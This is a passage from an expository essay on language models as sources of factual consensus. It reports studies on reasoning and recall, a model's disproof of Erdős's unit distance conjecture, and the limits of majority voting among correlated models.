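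Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced one model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The content of the reasoning mattered more. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had recalled, removed any statements that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, which restored most of the gain. But when the model had invented a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

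*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning helps most with facts that are hard to recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. Leading models could recall between 10% and 20% of facts only by reasoning. Turning reasoning on does not change the corpus or who wrote it, so a model's immediate answer cannot be a complete tally of what it has learned. However, a model can recall a widespread error as easily as a fact, so better recall is not a vote or an independent way of finding the truth.

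Models may not yet reason about facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised one model's scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same instruction did not raise scores in mathematics, where the researchers suspect that training on checkable tasks had already taught the models to reason effectively.

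Search can correct an old error by supplying texts at the time of the question, including ones written after training. Gracia's models, for example, chose the right version of a law once they saw dates and a label on the correction. But the texts a model finds can have the same problems as the corpus on a smaller scale. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts from different sources, for instance one from a government registry and two from social media users. The models generally favoured government and newspaper sources, but repeating a less credible source could reverse the preference. This could happen even when the repeated table came from the same user, so one person in effect got two votes. Telling some of the models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect but did not remove it.

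### An answer that most experts thought was wrong

In May 2026 a language model settled a question that a vote among experts would have gotten wrong. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points lie in a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the largest possible number of pairs, $u(n)$, is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

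OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI was testing the general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems and had not trained it specifically for mathematics.

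The idea starts from Erdős's grid of whole-number points, where the number of neighbours at a given distance depends on how many ways the square of that distance can be written as a sum of two squares. For example, $25 = 5^2 + 0^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$, so a point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at distance 5, and shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns those distances into 1. The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of larger and more complicated number systems, which contain many more elements of size one, and turned these back into points in the plane.

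In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) check and simplify the disproof, and write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. Noga Alon calls this the common belief, and Timothy Gowers says he had thought about the problem a little but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. No one polled the experts, but a count of their written opinions would almost certainly have given the wrong answer.

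Mathematicians' opinions about Erdős's conjecture were hardly independent. Thomas Bloom notes that Erdős repeated his belief for decades, and that most people who worked on the problem probably spent their effort trying to prove him right. Erdős was in effect an opinion leader, and everyone had the same evidence in the long failure to improve on his grid. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time trying to disprove the conjecture, believe that the grid could generalise to other number systems, and know enough about a distant field to finish the argument.

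Algebraic number theorists had long known the number systems that the proof needs, and the model presumably learned about them from text, so a defender of the crowd could credit human authors with the ingredients. But those authors were writing about other questions, so their work contains no votes on this one. The model combined what they knew, as in the simulated questions that no single expert could answer, but on a far larger scale. Even if a majority had doubted the conjecture, their votes could have supplied only the answer "false", without the construction that shows why.

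The proof therefore reaches the truth in a different way. It is reliable because anyone with the training can check its steps, and one valid proof outweighs any number of contrary opinions. However, this proof is evidence about a heavily post-trained model with time to reason, and it reveals little about how a base model answers a question about knuckles.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents that later arrived at the same central approach to the problem using a different model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. The system worked over 15 rounds, carrying forward partial results and failed attempts. Gowers suggests that the first hint an expert would have needed was to look for a counterexample. Prevailing opinion had discouraged mathematicians from looking for one.

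## Whether polling several models restores the conditions

A text corpus makes a poor jury, but a user can form another by asking several language models the same closed question, or asking one model many times, and taking the majority answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) treat both practices as applications of the theorem in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

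Polling several models restores the conditions that concern the form of the vote. The user fixes the question and the possible answers beforehand, so each output is an answer to that question and counts as one vote. Novels, advertisements and prolific posters no longer distort the count, although they may have influenced how the models answer.

Polling several models does not ensure that the independence and competence conditions hold. The models have learned from overlapping text, and if most of them have picked up the same misconception, the majority answer will repeat it.

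### One model asked many times

In a method called self-consistency, developers sample one model repeatedly and keep the most frequent answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a well-known early result in which Google's PaLM solved 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with a single attempt at each, and 74.4% when the most frequent of 40 answers was used.

For a given question, the attempts are independent because the software draws each one separately from the same probabilities. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. Voting can therefore remove scattered errors, but it can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one.

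Voting can therefore reduce accuracy on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites results from *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) for two small models on graduate-level science questions. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error repeats from one attempt to the next. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. They write the error of attempt $k$ at question $j$, measured in powers of ten, as

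$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the further error that all its attempts at question $j$ share, and $u_{jk}$ varies between attempts. Averaging many attempts shrinks only $u_{jk}$. In the median model, $c_j$ accounted for about 91% of the variance in the errors, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If the attempts at each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature to make the attempts more varied changed a group's error by at most about 1%.

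For a fixed question, the attempts were almost perfectly independent but often shared a large error, an example of the conflict Dietrich describes between independence and competence.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the smaller model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The rate was higher with reasoning for both sizes on all five sets of questions. But reasoning also left fewer problems that the model usually got wrong. Across eight models, a vote among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors on these mathematics problems, whether or not the models reasoned. In 280 comparisons, no method that gave more weight to confident attempts clearly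 beat a plain vote.

Changing the prompt between attempts can make the errors differ a little more. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model with three different prompts to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so voting produced only a small part of the possible gain.

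### Panels of different models

A second model could correct an error that the first always makes, unless it makes the same error. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards that record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. On one of them, Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

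In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) examined how such errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. Across 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula for correlated voters, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

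The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have reached about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. Weighting the models by accuracy hardly helped. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key is itself a majority vote, but the panel was meant to reproduce that key and failed to.

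Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be among independent voters. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 91% of those. Independent voters with the same average accuracy would all agree on about 3% of questions and would almost never be wrong when they did. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certainly right, but at least two of them dissent 61% of the time. So if a large panel hardly ever splits, either the questions are easy or its members share errors.

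Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses, a task that developers often give them when comparing or training other models. These are the results for 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Average correlation | Effective number of voters | Majority's accuracy |
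|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The five small models with six leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row come from different companies, yet they count as fewer than one and a half independent voters. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made the errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still the most accurate. On another set of questions, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

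Unequal competence also hurts a panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models without internet access an exam of 305 four-option questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Whether voting helps depends on what the vote is compared with, though Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average. The vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate than that and beat 11 of the 15 models. But it fell far short of the theorem's prediction that 15 independent voters with the same average competence would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which the researchers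 take as a sign that the group collectively knew the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right about 98.7% of the time.

More models cannot overcome a correlation that stays fixed. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how often the majority of an unlimited number of equally good models would still be wrong. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the models share. If each model has competence $p$ and the scores have correlation $\rho$, the majority's error rate approaches

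$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Li and Hai estimated $\rho$ from 174,384 votes by 28 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a program was correct. For open-weight models from different families, $\rho$ was about 0.6. This is the correlation between hidden scores, so it is not directly comparable with the correlations between errors above. With $p = 0.8$, the formula gives an error rate of about 14%. One model would be wrong 20% of the time, so even an infinite panel would remove less than a third of the errors. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them gained almost nothing.

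Majority rule may also be the wrong rule when some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a faulty program does more harm than rejecting a good one, the panel should require more than a simple majority to accept a program. Li and Hai chose thresholds using half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the thresholds reduced the loss from errors by 15.7% compared with majority rule. More than four fifths of this reduction came from accounting for the unequal harm of different errors, and the rest from modelling the correlation.

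### Panels that improved the answer

Some mixed panels do much better. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) took one answer per problem from each of four models by different developers. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel's most frequent answer was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for a vote among 32 attempts by one of the models. Stronger models on the panel could explain part of that gap, so Liu also compared panels whose members were equally accurate. The mixed panels still led by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, though each of the 30 problems counts for more than three points.

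The panel's errors were correlated here too, at 0.47, but Liu's measurements suggest why the vote could still work. An answer in this competition can be any whole number up to 999, and the four models never all gave the same wrong one. Plurality rule suits questions with this many possible answers. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the models all chose the same wrong answer 3% of the time, and a unanimous panel was right only 77% of the time.

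Discussion can also help, although it makes the final votes less independent. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar, then exchange short messages until they agreed on a figure. The average of the three initial estimates was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and discussion reduced this to about 2.5. Showing the models each other's estimates without discussion helped less.

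The researchers found similar improvements when the models rated 100 conference papers and when they forecast 44 results in the 2026 football World Cup. The forecasts are good evidence because no model could have read the results during training. The researchers also tested groups of three copies of one model on two tasks, estimating disks and rating papers, and discussion did not improve their answers.

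Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that discussion among copies of a model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Mixing models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with groups of copies. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a group of copies of the best model.

A model in a mixed group may receive a consideration it had missed, and it can accept a correction because the reasons are good. The followers Goldman describes add evidence in the same way when they check a leader's reasons before agreeing. Copies of one model are less likely to give each other new considerations, which fits the results for both mixed groups and groups of copies.

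Whether a panel succeeds also depends on what it is compared with. The improvements in disk counting were over the group's average, which is easier to beat than its best member. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest model when the members' abilities are very unequal. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting other models overrule the majority among one model's attempts could improve a weaker model, but did not establish an advantage over using the more accurate model. A panel is therefore most useful to someone who does not know which model is best for the question.

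A panel can weight its models better if the answers to earlier questions are available. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of various events and scored them by average squared error, where lower is better. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the plain average of the forecasts scored 0.313. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions lowered this to 0.241, which was better than any single model's score. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so even the weighted panel showed little ability to predict the events, and the plain average did worse than a constant 50%.

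Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, and the weights had almost no relation to accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher forecast from those models lowered the result. Polling had restored the rule of one vote each, but the gain required giving that rule up, as it did with the nine models that Rozza and colleagues combined.

### Why models make the same mistakes

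Training on the same text is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, since a mistake repeated on many web pages can reach every model in a panel. Some of the errors Liu examined fit this explanation. In one, all the models gave a chemical quantity in the unit textbooks normally use, although the question required a different one.

However, the large studies of correlation did not measure the effect of training text. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models by company, architecture, size and accuracy, but not by training text. Pairs with the same company or architecture made more similar errors. The similarity within a company could come from shared text, shared methods or both.

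Models' errors may also be correlated because some questions are hard for all of them, just as a hot courtroom can make jurors err together. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used, estimating the difficulty of each question. When they accounted for difficulty, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

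This does not prove that difficulty was the cause. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question on which all the models share a misconception looks just like a hard one. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation between the models almost vanished, but it returned as they added more varied models. They conclude that they cannot tell from the data which of the two explanations is right.

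Two of the other studies measured difficulty from outside the panel and found that it explained much less. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people who had labelled each pair of sentences. This accounted for about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues used the errors of small models to estimate difficulty for the leading ones. Adjusting for this estimate left the correlation on their main set of questions almost unchanged, at 0.47. But leading models may find different questions hard than people or small models do, so neither measure rules out difficulty as the explanation.

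Some shared failures come from the questions themselves. In the Colombian exam, two of the questions that almost every model missed were about a resolution whose text the researchers had not supplied. Others had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and one had a misprint in its answers. Changing the models' training text would not make a panel reliable on the misprinted question.

Post-training methods might also make models alike. To test this, Hossain and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to three open-weight models, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This counts against the idea that this kind of reinforcement learning explains the high correlation among leading models, though the researchers did not reproduce a commercial company's full training process.

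Evidence from open-ended writing suggests that some similarity is already present in base models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used a small amount of post-training to teach a base model the form of a metaphor, without using any of the topics they later tested. The model already tended to make certain comparisons, such as time to a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich did not make the model use that comparison. That took five to seven copies of the example.

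A comparison's frequency in the corpus did not by itself predict whether the model preferred it. The experiment is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because metaphors have no wrong answers. The paper attributes the similarity to next-token training, but that includes the training method as well as the text.

To separate the effects of training text and model type, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts, train different kinds of model on the same text, and compare their errors. None of these studies did so. Shared text is therefore a plausible cause of the correlation, and probably one of several, but no one has yet measured how much of the correlation it explains.
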